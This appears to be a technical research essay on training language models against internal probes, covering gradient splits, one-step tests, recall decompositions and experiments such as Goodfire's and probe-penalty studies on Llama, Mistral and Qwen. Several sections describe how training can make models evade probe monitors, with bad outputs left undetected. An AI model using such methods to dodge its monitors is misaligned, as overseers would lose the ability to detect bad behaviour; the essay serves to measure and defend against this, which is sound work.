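The split matters most when the gradient flows through the probe. If the probe score is instead part of the reward and the code treats it as a constant, the penalty's gradient has no component along an exactly silent direction. AdamW's rescaling can still give the update a component along that direction, so it is best to split both the penalty's gradient and its share of the applied update, u_pen.

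### The Fisher matrix

A language model's output is a probability distribution over tokens, so a natural measure of how much a step changed the output is the KL divergence between the distributions before and after. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. For a small step v in the weights (not AdamW's second moment, which has the same letter),

KL ≈ ½·vᵀFv, where F = E[∇log p(y)·∇log p(y)ᵀ]

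F is the Fisher matrix, averaged over a set of prompts and over outputs y that the model samples. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) derives this second-order approximation of the divergence in a few lines. At v = 0 the divergence is zero. Its gradient there, −E[∇log p(y)], is also zero because the probabilities of all outputs add up to one. The first term that can be nonzero is therefore the second-order one, and its matrix of second derivatives is F.

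The formula can also take this form:

½·vᵀFv = ½·E[(∇log p(y)·v)²]

The right-hand side is zero only if ∇log p(y)·v = 0 for every output the model can produce, which is the condition for a silent direction. The Fisher matrix also measures how much nearly silent directions affect the outputs, and these directions probably matter more in a real model.

An easy mistake is to compute F from the tokens in the data instead of tokens sampled from the model. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, and a step v raises the first token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) at a rate of 1. Then ∇log p·v is 0.1 for the likely token and −0.9 for the other, and the average square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If the data contains the likely token, a script that uses only that token gets 0.01, which makes the step's effect on the outputs look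 nine times smaller than it is. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that the two versions agree if the data follows the model's distribution, which is rarely true of text that a developer chose because it is toxic.

### Projection onto output gradients

F has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can store it for a large model. A common approximation comes from continual learning, where a network learns new tasks without forgetting old ones. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, keep new training steps perpendicular to the gradients of the network's outputs on old examples. The same calculation splits a penalty gradient:

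1. Choose a set of prompts and compute the gradient of an output, such as one token's logit, on each.
2. Convert these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length one, u₁ to u_k, that span the same space.
3. Add up the components of g_pen along them: g_out = Σ (g_pen·uᵢ)·uᵢ.
4. Subtract to get the rest: g_silent = g_pen − g_out.

The output share is then ‖g_out‖²/‖g_pen‖².

Farajtabar and colleagues use gradients of the outputs rather than the loss because the loss gradient is close to zero on an example that the network already fits well. It therefore contains almost no information about which steps would change the answer. Dery and colleagues compute their neutral part from loss gradients, so it is a poor substitute for g_silent.

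The approximation only partly protected outputs in the original experiments. A small network learned to classify handwritten digits under five different shufflings of the pixels, one after another, with 200 stored gradients. At the end, it correctly classified 79.5% of the digits under the first shuffling, compared with 60.6% without the projection and 93.2% when trained on all the tasks together. Some of the shortfall probably comes from using old gradients after the weights had changed. Farajtabar and colleagues also found that large learning rates made the method worse.

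In a language model with ten million trainable weights, the span of 200 output gradients contains on average 0.002% of a random vector's squared length. A penalty gradient with 1% of its squared length in that span would be logged as 99% silent, although it overlaps with the output gradients 500 times as much as chance would predict. Anyone who reports an output share should also report the figure for a random vector.

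Adding prompts can only enlarge the span, so it can only raise the output share. The share can become large even when a step along the penalty gradient barely changes the outputs. Suppose the output has the gradient (1, 0) on one prompt and (1, 0.01) on another, and the penalty gradient is (0, 1). With only the first prompt, the penalty gradient is entirely silent. With both, the span is the whole plane, so no part of the penalty gradient is silent. Yet if each output is the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of one, a step along (0, 1) produces 20,000 times less KL divergence than an equal step along (1, 0). The projection doesn't reflect the size of the effect, which vᵀFv measures.

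### Which outputs, and on which prompts

The choice of prompts also affects results in language models. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the components of the safety-training gradient that lay along loss gradients from general-purpose datasets, using one gradient per dataset. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 3.33% of the questions in SimpleQA, a hard factual benchmark, before safety training and 1.57% after ordinary safety training with DPO. Removing one direction computed from helpfulness data gave 1.94%, while removing one computed from truthfulness data gave 3.17%.

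With both directions, the score stayed between 3.24% and 3.37% as the number of samples for each varied from 50 to 200. How often the directions were computed mattered more. Recomputing them every five steps gave 3.35%, but computing them only once gave 1.50%, no better than leaving the gradient unchanged. These differences are less than two percentage points on a benchmark that the model mostly fails, so they are only suggestive, but they match what one would expect. A penalty split should use current gradients, computed on prompts that bring out the behaviour in question as well as on ordinary ones.

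What the projection holds fixed also matters. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, start from a trained network and move its weights as far as possible along directions that barely affect its outputs. In one comparison, they changed an image classifier's internal representations by the same large amount while holding different quantities fixed on 512 images. The classifier kept 99.3% of its predictions on those images when they held all the logits fixed, 87.5% when they held each image's loss fixed, and 79.3% when they held only the average loss fixed.

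The gap can be wider in reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues took ten agents that drove a boat properly round a track in a simple grid world, and looked for different policies that earned the same proxy reward. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single tile, which earned the reward without progress round the track. A direction that leaves the reward unchanged may therefore change the agent's behaviour substantially.

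Some null-space methods hold the activations fixed instead. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts the change Δ in a weight matrix so that ΔK = 0, where K contains the matrix's inputs on general reasoning data. The matrix then produces the same activations on that data. This is a sensible way to protect a model's abilities, but it is the wrong way to split the gradient of an internal-state penalty, because rotating the residual stream would count as a change even though it leaves every output unchanged.

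Whichever choices are made, the split can be tested by taking a small step along g_silent and measuring the KL divergence on prompts that were not in the set. If the outputs change about as much as they do after a step of the same size along g_pen, the original prompts missed some directions that affect outputs.

### The threshold between silent and not silent

With the Fisher matrix F, we can define a silent direction more cleanly as one whose curvature, vᵀFv for a unit vector v, is below some threshold. But there is no natural place to set the threshold. Huang and colleagues computed every curvature in a recurrent network with 4,611 weights, trained to remember three bits. (They measured output change by squared differences, which is equivalent to using F if the outputs have normally distributed noise.) The curvatures fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap. A threshold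 of 10⁻⁷ times the largest curvature makes 37% of directions silent, 10⁻⁵ makes 80% silent and 10⁻³ makes 96% silent.

They avoid a hard cut-off with a soft projection, which multiplies the gradient's component along each direction by

1/(1 + c/μ)

where c is the direction's curvature and μ is the threshold. Flat directions pass almost unchanged and sharp ones nearly vanish. In matrix form the result is (I + F/μ)⁻¹·g, which a script can compute from products of F with single vectors, and each product costs about as much as one gradient. For an image model with 22 million weights and 512 images, a product took about a second and a full step about a minute on one H200 processor. That is affordable now and then on a language model with small adapters, though not at every step.

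Moving the weights along flat directions can change a model's representations a lot with little effect on its outputs. Using the soft projection, the researchers changed that image model's weights by only 1.3% of their length. Its representations became less similar to the original's than those of seven other trained models, and even less similar than those of an untrained network, yet its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percent. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the theory for networks without nonlinearities. In these networks, the hidden representations can drift continuously while the outputs stay exactly the same, and the drift affects what a linear decoder such as a probe can read. Neither result shows that a penalty will move the weights this way, only that it could do so with little or no effect on the outputs.

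### A one-step test

A cheaper test needs neither F nor a projection:

1. Copy the model. Record its penalty, its next-token probabilities on a fixed set of texts, and an independent judge's verdicts on a sample of its responses.
2. Take a small step on the penalty alone, using g_pen or a multiple of u_pen.
3. Record the fall in the penalty, the KL divergence from the original outputs and the change in judged behaviour.
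4. Go back to the original weights, and repeat with several random steps of equal size.

Each random step should be as long as the penalty step in every weight matrix, not only in total. Otherwise, if the probe reads a middle layer, much of each random step would change later layers, where the penalty's gradient is zero.

If the penalty step lowers the probe score but changes the outputs no more than a random step does, the penalty is acting mostly on the activations rather than the outputs. If it produces a hundred times the KL divergence of a random step, it is clearly changing the outputs, but the change may only be in punctuation, so the test also needs a judge to assess whether it matters. It also helps to look at the largest per-token divergences, because the average can miss a change in a few decisive tokens, such as the ones that begin a refusal.

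For a small step, the fall in the penalty is proportional to the step's length, while the KL divergence is proportional to the square of that length. The ratio between them therefore depends on the step size and can't be interpreted without it. Dividing the KL divergence by the square of the fall in the penalty removes this dependence. Repeating the test with a step twice as long also checks whether the step is small enough, since the divergence should roughly quadruple.

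Judged behaviour is the hardest of the three to measure. If 10% of responses are bad, a sample of 1,000 gives a standard error of almost one percentage point, far more than one training step is likely to change. A way round this is to keep the same responses and ask how the step changed their probabilities. To first order, the rate r of bad responses changes by

Δr ≈ E[(B − r)·Δlog π(y)]

where B is 1 for a bad response and 0 for a good one. If the step lowers the log-probability of every bad response by 0.009 and raises that of every good one by 0.001, the rate falls from 10% to 9.91%. Fresh samples would almost never reveal such a small change, but this estimate can, because its noise shrinks along with the step. It covers only the kinds of response already in the sample.

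Research on multi-task learning uses the same kind of lookahead to decide which tasks to train together. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, take a step on task i, measure task j's loss on the same batch, and then restore the weights. They define the affinity of i for j as

1 − (loss of j after the step)/(loss of j before the step)

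so a positive value means that training on i helps j. The measure isn't symmetric, and for a penalty it makes sense to compute it in both directions. A step on the task loss alone might also lower the penalty.

Two published methods need less computation than the trial step. *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization* (2025) trains on groups of tasks in turn and measures the affinities from the real updates, so it needs no copies, but alternating the losses changes the training. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2026) replaces the trial step with the inner product of one task's update and the other's gradient, much like an entry in the running account of both losses. That update includes the shared momentum, so for a penalty the method would count the task's earlier gradients as part of the penalty's effect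 unless the script kept separate averages. A first-order estimate also can't replace the trial step for outputs, because the KL divergence from the current model has no first-order term and the estimate would always be zero.

### A toy model over a whole run

All of these measurements describe one moment in training, which can be misleading, as a toy model shows. Suppose training can adjust two activations, a and b, directly. The model's output is a, the probe measures a + b, and the task loss is ½(a − 1)². Training starts at (1, 1) and uses plain gradient descent with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1.

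The task gradient is (a − 1, 0), which is zero at the start. The penalty gradient is (0.1, 0.1), so the first step lowers both a and b by 0.01. These two changes lower the probe's score equally. Changing b doesn't affect the output, so half of the fall in the score is silent.

Once a is below 1, the task gradient starts to push it back up. At a = 0.9 the task and penalty gradients on a cancel, and a stops moving, but no task gradient opposes the penalty on b.

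| Steps | a | b | Fall in probe score | Silent part of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.020 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.165 | 61% |
| 30 | 0.904 | 0.700 | 0.396 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 1.100 | 91% |

Over the 100 steps, the penalty pushed a by −1.0 in total and the task loss pushed it back by 0.9. A split measured at the first step doesn't predict the final one. Measuring more often would not have helped, because the penalty's gradient is (0.1, 0.1) at every step, so splitting it always gives 50%. The amount of the penalty's push that the task loss undoes does change over the steps.

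This suggests setting the threshold μ to about 1/(ηT), where η is the learning rate and T is the number of steps. Without the task loss, a constant penalty gradient g would move the weights by ηTg over the run. Along a direction where the task loss has curvature c, the movement stops at about g/c. A direction therefore behaves as silent over the whole run only if c is well below 1/(ηT). In the toy model, 1/(ηT) is 0.1. A soft projection with μ = 0.1 multiplies the component along a by 0.09 and leaves the component along b unchanged. It predicts that 92% of the fall will be silent, compared with a true figure of 91%.

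The rule assumes plain gradient descent, constant curvature and, most importantly, a task loss that resists the change in outputs. Whether the last assumption holds depends on the behaviour. If the model cheats because cheating earns task reward, the task loss will oppose the change, and the early split may mislead as it does in the toy model. If the model sometimes writes insults that don't affect the task, the task loss won't restore them after the penalty removes them, so the early split is a better guide.

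Huang and colleagues saw something similar in a real network. As a comparison for their own method, they trained the three-bit memory network on its task with a penalty on similarity to its original representations. The task loss rose above their limit within the first 20 of 600 steps, and nearly all of the internal change happened before the loss fell again. A one-step test early in training would have shown large changes in the outputs, but the finished network could do its task again with different internals. The hydrology models also kept their fit while an internal quantity changed a lot.

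Fifty and colleagues compared affinities measured at different points in training, using nine tasks of recognising attributes of faces. Task groups chosen from affinities averaged over the whole run beat random groups by 5.13%. Using only the first quarter reduced that improvement to 3.67%, and the middle and final quarters also did worse than the full average. At the very start, all the tasks seemed to help each other about equally. Measuring every 10 steps worked as well as measuring every step, but measuring every 100 steps gave an improvement of only 2.06%. Repeated one-step tests of a penalty show how its immediate effect changes. To find the net result, a developer also has to compare the current model with the one from before training.

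### Moving the activations directly

A related check changes the activations instead of the weights. It adds a multiple of the probe's direction w to the activations at the probe's layer and measures whether the outputs change more than they do when random vectors of the same length are added. The check is needed because a probe can read a direction that the model does not use, as in the toy model, where the probe read h₁ but the model used h₂ to write insults.

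If moving the activations along w has no effect on the text, a penalty can easily lower the score and leave the text unchanged. It may still change the text, though, because it acts on weights in earlier layers, which can also affect other activations. Suppose one weight controls both h₁ and h₂. When the penalty lowers that weight to reduce h₁, h₂ also falls and the insults stop, even though changing h₁ alone wouldn't affect the text.

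A positive result isn't conclusive either. In the model with a and b, the probe's direction is (1, 1). Moving the activations along it changes the output, yet 91% of the fall in the score was silent. The check therefore supplements the one-step test, which includes whatever else the earlier weights control.

Training may also change whether the model uses a direction. Yeung and Ramaswamy's student project, which used a probe's score as the reward, is a small example. Before and after this training, they added the probe's direction at the end of the model's reasoning, scaled to the length of the average activation vector.

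| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, probe's direction added | Accuracy, random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before probe reward | 57.7% | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| After probe reward | 23.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the direction had become partly causal. As a control, they tried another direction that also predicted correctness but that training had not rewarded, and it did 1.5 points worse than random.

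The evidence is weak. Most of the 8.3-point gap between the two directions after training comes from the random direction lowering accuracy. The probe's direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points over the unchanged model, and with twice the added length it did 5.2 points worse than random. Before training, at half the length, the gap was already 7.2 points the other way. Each figure comes from about 100 partial solutions, so if the two samples were independent, the standard error of the 8.3-point gap would be nearly 6 points. Using a thousand partial solutions would bring it below 2, and testing several random directions would show whether the drop to 17.0% was a fluke.

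## Testing whether behaviour or detectability changed

Comparing the finished model with the original requires a way to judge behaviour without the probe, because a lower probe score can mean either that the model behaves better or that the probe detects bad behaviour less well. The judge could be a person, a text classifier, another language model with a search engine, or an exact check such as running the code the model wrote.

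A judge that reads only outputs can still miss the same cases as the probe, because the probe's training labels often come from that judge. Suppose a text classifier misses sarcastic insults, and a developer uses it both to label the probe's training data and to grade the final model. The penalty then doesn't discourage sarcastic insults. If the model switches from open insults to sarcastic ones, the probe and classifier scores will both improve. It therefore helps to have people check a random sample of outputs from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

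The judge should grade a random sample of all outputs, including those the probe didn't flag, to find what the probe missed. It should also record what the model now writes in place of the toxic outputs, because a polite answer, a refusal and gibberish all count as non-toxic.

### Splitting the flagged rate

With such a judge, a developer can split a fall in the number of flagged outputs. Let r be the fraction of outputs that are bad and c the probe's recall, the fraction of bad outputs that it flags. Ignoring false alarms for now, the flagged rate is r·c. For example:

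| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 40% | 30% |
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Flagged outputs | 38% | 4.5% |
| Bad outputs that the probe misses | 2% | 25.5% |

The flagged rate falls by 33.5 points. If recall had stayed at 0.95, the probe would have flagged 28.5% of the new model's outputs, so 9.5 points of the fall come from better behaviour and the other 24 from the probe's lower recall.

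This calculation changes the behaviour first and the recall second. Reversing the order attributes only 1.5 points to better behaviour and 32 to lost detection, because a probe that misses most bad outputs barely registers a change in their number. The first order is usually more useful because it shows the improvement an undamaged probe would have measured, but a report should state which order it uses.

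The bottom row of the table matters most for safety. Bad outputs that nobody would catch became almost thirteen times as common, even though bad outputs overall became a quarter less common.

False positives add a third part. If f is the fraction of good outputs that the probe flags, the flagged rate is r·c + (1 − r)·f, and its fall from before training (subscript 0) to after (subscript 1) is

(r₀ − r₁)·(c₀ − f₀) + r₁·(c₀ − c₁) + (1 − r₁)·(f₀ − f₁)

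Suppose f falls from 5% to 1% in the example. The flagged rate then goes from 41% to 5.2%. Of this 35.8-point fall, 9 points come from better behaviour, 24 from lost recall and 2.8 from fewer false alarms. Better behaviour now contributes slightly less because the good outputs that replace bad ones sometimes trigger the probe too.

When the bad behaviour is rare, most flagged outputs can be false alarms. If 1% of outputs are bad and recall stays at 0.95, the same fall in the false-alarm rate f lowers the flagged rate from 5.9% to 1.9%, even though the behaviour has not changed.

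Because a penalty can lower all the scores without changing their ranking, it is best to measure recall at both the old threshold and a new one that gives the same false-positive rate on the new model's good outputs as before. If recall in the example rose from 0.15 to 0.90 at the new threshold, changing the threshold would be enough to recover most of the lost detections.

The number of bad outputs in the sample limits how precisely recall can be estimated. A thousand outputs from the new model contain about 300 bad ones, so the standard error of the recall is about 0.02. If only 1% of outputs were bad, the sample would contain ten, and the standard error would be about 0.11. The judge's errors can matter more than this sampling noise. If 40% of the new model's outputs are still bad but the judge misses a quarter of them, the measured rate will be 30%, and the apparent improvement in behaviour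 will be due entirely to the judge's errors.

### Crossing texts with weights

Lost detection can itself have two causes. The new model may write bad outputs of a kind that the probe detects less well, or its weights may produce different activations on the same text. A developer can separate these causes because a language model can process any text, including text that another model wrote:

1. Collect bad outputs from the old model and the new one, using the independent judge.
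2. Run each output, together with its prompt, through both the old and the new weights, and record the activations.
3. Apply the same probe at the same threshold to all four sets of activations.

In the example, this might give the following recalls:

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's bad outputs | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| New model's bad outputs | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Recall drops by 0.80 in total. Under the old weights, changing the text lowers it by 0.55, from 0.95 to 0.40. Under the new weights, the same change lowers it by 0.65, from 0.80 to 0.15. On average, the change in text accounts for 0.60 of the drop and the change in weights for the remaining 0.20. Of the 24 points that lost detection takes off the flagged rate, 18 come from the text and 6 from the weights.

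The two orders split the lost recall differently because the changes reinforce each other. The new weights lower recall by 0.15 on the old text but by 0.25 on the new text, and averaging the two orders divides the extra 0.10 equally between the causes. Someone who doesn't run the old text through the new weights can compute only one of the orders. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) tested some of the combinations of text and weights and attributed about 70% of the lost recall to changed text.

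Running both the old and new weights on both sets of text can reveal a change in the finished model's internal states that doesn't show in its text. If training had only rotated the residual stream, the probe's recall on both sets would be low under the new weights and stay high under the old ones. A reward computed from a frozen copy can't favour such a rotation, so evasion of that reward should appear mostly as changed text. A penalty differentiated through the probe can produce either pattern.

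A drop in the probe's recall due to changed text isn't necessarily evasion. Suppose 40 of every 100 outputs are bad and the probe flags 24 of them. Training then replaces 20 of the flagged outputs with good ones and changes nothing else. The probe now flags only 4 of the remaining 20 bad outputs, so its recall has fallen from 0.60 to 0.20, even though no output became harder to detect.

The share of all outputs that are missed helps distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in detectability. It stays at 16% in this example but rises from 2% to 25.5% in the main example, an increase that removing easy cases can't explain. The two models may also misbehave on different prompts, so it is worth repeating the crossing on only the prompts where both produced bad outputs.

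### Training, held-out and retrained probes

The crossing shows why one probe lost recall, but another probe might still work. Wehner and Fritz used three kinds in the toxicity experiment, where all of them still ranked toxic responses well after training, and each kind answers a different question:

- The **training probe** supplies the penalty. If it fails on the trained model, the penalty is no longer a measure of the behaviour.
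- A **held-out probe** reads the original model's activations when a developer fits it, and plays no part in training. If it fails too, the damage has spread beyond the training probe.
- A **retrained probe** learns from the trained model's own activations. If it works, the information is still there in a form that this type of probe can read.

The combinations are more informative than any single result, provided that the developer tests all the probes on the same bad and good outputs:

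| Training probe | Held-out probes | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Work | Works | Detectability is intact |
| Fails | Work | Works | The activations have moved past one probe's boundary |
| Fails | Fail | Works | The information has moved, and every old probe is out of date |
| Fails | Fail | Fails | The information is gone, this type of probe can't read it, or there are too few labelled examples |

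A developer can recover from the third pattern by fitting a new probe, but only with reliable labels for the new model's outputs. Such labels are easy to get for toxicity but hard to get for deception, and that difficulty is one reason to use a probe for deception.

Held-out probes are not fully independent of the probe used in training. If training shifts the activations by a distance δ against the training probe's unit direction w, the score of a held-out probe with unit direction u changes by −δ·(u·w). At a cosine similarity of 0.25, the held-out probe's score falls by a quarter as much as the training probe's. Probes from other layers, of other types or from other data give a stricter test. Held-out probes also stop being independent if the developer uses them to choose λ or to decide which checkpoint to keep.

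Whether a probe still works after training can also depend on the position of the tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on judgments such as who wrote a text. It reports that base-model probes still worked on the tokens of the text itself, but training had reorganised the information at the position where the model forms its answer, and in some models had degraded it. A held-out probe that works on prompts may therefore fail on responses.

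Fine-tuning can shift a probe's direction slightly even without a penalty. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to play each of 30 personas. They fitted probes on the original and fine-tuned weights, then tested each probe on both sets of weights. The old and new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97. For the Darwin persona, their scores on 14,400 statements had a rank correlation of 0.99. The probes were trained on the same datasets, which is essential for this comparison because different samples alone can produce probes with very different directions.

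### Adversarial removal

A large gap between a training probe and a retrained one appeared well before the current dispute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small neural networks on tweets. One task was to predict a tweet's sentiment, and another was to predict whether it mentioned another user. They wanted the networks' internal states to contain no information about the author's race, gender or age. (For race, they used dialect as a proxy.)

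A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the protected attribute from the internal state. The adversary's gradient was reversed before it reached the rest of the network, so the rest of the network learned to make the adversary fail. This is an internal-state penalty whose probe keeps learning throughout training.

In the sentiment network, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to 49.0%, where chance is 50%. It looked as if the information was gone. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. The pattern held for every pair of task and attribute:

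| Task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary performed near chance in all four cases. The penalty removed some information about race, but hardly any about gender or age. Larger adversaries, heavier weights on the adversarial loss and groups of adversaries all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information.

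A likely explanation is that the adversary was always slightly out of date. The network only had to defeat the adversary's current weights, and it could change again once the adversary caught up. A new classifier trained on a fixed network doesn't have this problem. A probe's failure during training is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone, even if the probe kept learning throughout.

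### Information that is present but unused

Elazar and Goldberg treated recoverable information as a failure because a network could base its decisions on it, but a retrained probe's success doesn't prove that the model does so. A model may have to represent an insulting comment as insulting in order to answer politely. A probe fitted on such comments would then work well even on a model that always answers politely.

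The probe may not depend on anything the model has worked out. Activations carry much information about the words in the text, so a new probe can learn the label from the words if they reveal it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) recommends comparing any new probe with a classifier that sees only the text, on prompts whose wording doesn't reveal the answer. Another check, described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), gives each word a random label and measures how well a probe learns those labels. If it learns them almost as well as the real ones, much of its accuracy comes from its own capacity.

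Testing whether a model uses the information requires an intervention. Amnesic probing (2021) removes the directions that a probe identifies and measures how the model's performance changes, with random directions as a control. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the original work found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the probed property matters to the task. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could read many task variables from the activations of models that solve Sudoku and mazes, but removing the corresponding directions affected performance about as little as removing random ones.

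Removal can also go wrong because the probe may identify the wrong directions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even under ideal conditions, where some features encode the concept perfectly and others encode only the main task. If the task features also separate the examples closest to the probe's boundary, a probe that maximises its margin will give those features some weight.

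A small example shows why. Let t be a task feature and p the feature for a concept such as toxicity. The toxic examples lie at (t, p) = (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the harmless ones at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The sign of p separates the two groups. A probe that uses only p has a margin of 1, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. A probe along the direction (1, 1) has a margin of √2, so training selects it, although half of its weight is on t.

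A penalty on this probe's score can fall because t fell, even if p did not change. Removing the probe's direction also loses task information, because it maps (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the same point, so the task feature no longer differs between them.

Kumar and colleagues found the same damage in real classifiers. They trained a model to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, using data that gave it no reason to rely on negation words. They then repeatedly fitted a probe for negation and removed its direction. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data they used for removal, accuracy eventually fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the model relied on negation.

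They also object to Elazar and Goldberg's use of recoverable information as the sign of failure, since a network may not use that information. Their alternative is to measure accuracy on examples where the usual correlation does not hold, such as contradictions without a negation word. The same approach works for judging behaviour. If toxicity usually occurs in arguments about politics, the judge should assess polite political arguments and insults on other subjects separately. This makes it easy to recognise a model that has only learned to avoid politics.

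### Goodfire's hallucination experiment

Goodfire published one of the fullest comparisons of behaviour and detectability in 2026, using Gemma-3-12B-IT, which has 12 billion weights. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote a long answer to a factual question.
2. One probe located the factual claims in the answer, and another estimated which of them were hallucinations.
3. For each flagged claim, the model received a separate prompt. It had to maintain, correct or retract the claim in a short passage.
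4. Two further probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, graded the passages on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Their scores supplied the reward.

All four probes had learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model that used web searches to check claims. Training lasted about 360 optimiser steps. The reward favoured good corrections and retractions but didn't punish hallucinations directly.

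Goodfire's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. The percentage refers to the number of false claims in an average answer, which was about 17.5 for the original model on 999 test questions. It also applies to the trained model together with the probes, which continue to flag claims while the model writes and choose the best of 32 attempted corrections. The counts in the paper, averaged over three runs, break down as follows:

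| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Corrections inserted while the model writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After subtracting claims that the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 12.5% |

The 35% occurs because an inserted correction makes the model more careful or stops it from building on an earlier mistake. The last row is a net figure that includes the harm from "correcting" true claims.

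Only the 10% reduction describes how the trained model behaves without help. By Gemini's count, this is a real change in behaviour, and it isn't explained by the model saying less, since both models made about 63 checkable claims per answer. However, much of the headline figure comes from running the probes while the model is in use. When each model wrote a single correction per flagged claim, the same setup reduced false claims by 31% with the original model and by about 57% with the trained one.

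The behaviour that the reward targeted improved much more. Before training, the model properly fixed or withdrew 17% of the false claims that the probes caught, as judged by Gemini. After training, it did so for 52%. But when the probes flagged a true claim by mistake, the original model maintained it 37% of the time, and the trained model almost never did. This happened because maintaining a claim earned no reward. The averages hide the problem because mistaken flags occurred only about 1.3 times per answer.

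The flagged-rate split can also be applied to the paper's counts. The two probes that detect hallucinations never supplied a reward, so they are close to held-out probes, although they did select the claims for training. They caught 10.9 false claims per answer before training and 9.6 afterwards, while their recall went from about 0.62 to 0.61. Fewer hallucinations account for about 1.1 of the 1.3-claim drop, and lower recall for about 0.2. Most of the change therefore came from behaviour, whereas in the invented example most of it came from lost detection, which accounted for 24 points.

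Goodfire also tested the reward probes on the trained model's activations. The trained model wrote 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim, and Goodfire used the probes to choose among them, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The chosen corrections succeeded about 55% of the time in both cases. Goodfire concludes that probes fitted on the original model work equally well on the trained one, and that the model could change its behaviour far more easily than its representations.

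The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is limited. The test covers the part of the crossing that holds the new text fixed and varies the weights. Because the reward came from a frozen copy, any evasion would have had to occur through the text, and the evidence against that is Gemini's grading, not the comparison of activations.

The weights may also have changed too little for this to be a demanding test of the probes. On the claims in the answers, the average KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities was below 0.02. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* excluded models trained only by reinforcement learning because the available ones had activations with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's. They therefore couldn't be used to test whether a probe still works after a model's activations change.

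Goodfire is also making these claims about its own method. The final grading used the same prompts and tools that were used to label the probes' training data, so a consistent error by Gemini could affect the probes, the reward and the result. Goodfire acknowledges this overlap, and its researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand. It also accepts that the model might learn to evade the probes with further training.

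Above all, no gradient passed through any of the probes, so the experiment doesn't test a penalty differentiated through the probe.

### When the gradient passes through the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does test that case, with a separate judge of behaviour. The researchers used versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that comply with harmful requests. At each step, the model wrote responses, a probe scored every token for harmfulness, and the gradient flowed back through the probe into LoRA adapters. The loss for each token was

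max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score and positive values mean harmful. A second term discouraged changes in the model's output on harmless instructions.

With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero but the behaviour barely changed. The average StrongREJECT score, which measures how much real help a response gives on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 on 100 harmful requests. This is the evasion that critics of such penalties predict, although newly fitted probes could still recognise harmfulness.

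The researchers then updated the probes after every change to the model, using the same labelled examples each time. Harmfulness now fell substantially, plausibly because the boundary followed the activations, so moving them past it no longer worked. The model could then lower the loss only by writing text that resembles harmless text, or by making harmful and harmless text impossible for the probes to tell apart.

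These runs don't support Nanda's guess that frequent refitting is more dangerous for later probes. The table shows the AUROC of new linear probes on the updated-probe runs. A "polytope" is a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any of them does. The third model, Qwen3-14B, was trained against probes for dishonesty.

| | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
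|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against a polytope | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The researchers trained these new probes on the same labelled datasets as the original ones and tested them on other examples from those datasets. The result therefore shows that probes can still separate harmful from harmless text under the new weights when the text is held fixed. A deployed monitor would have to classify the new model's own responses, which had changed a great deal.

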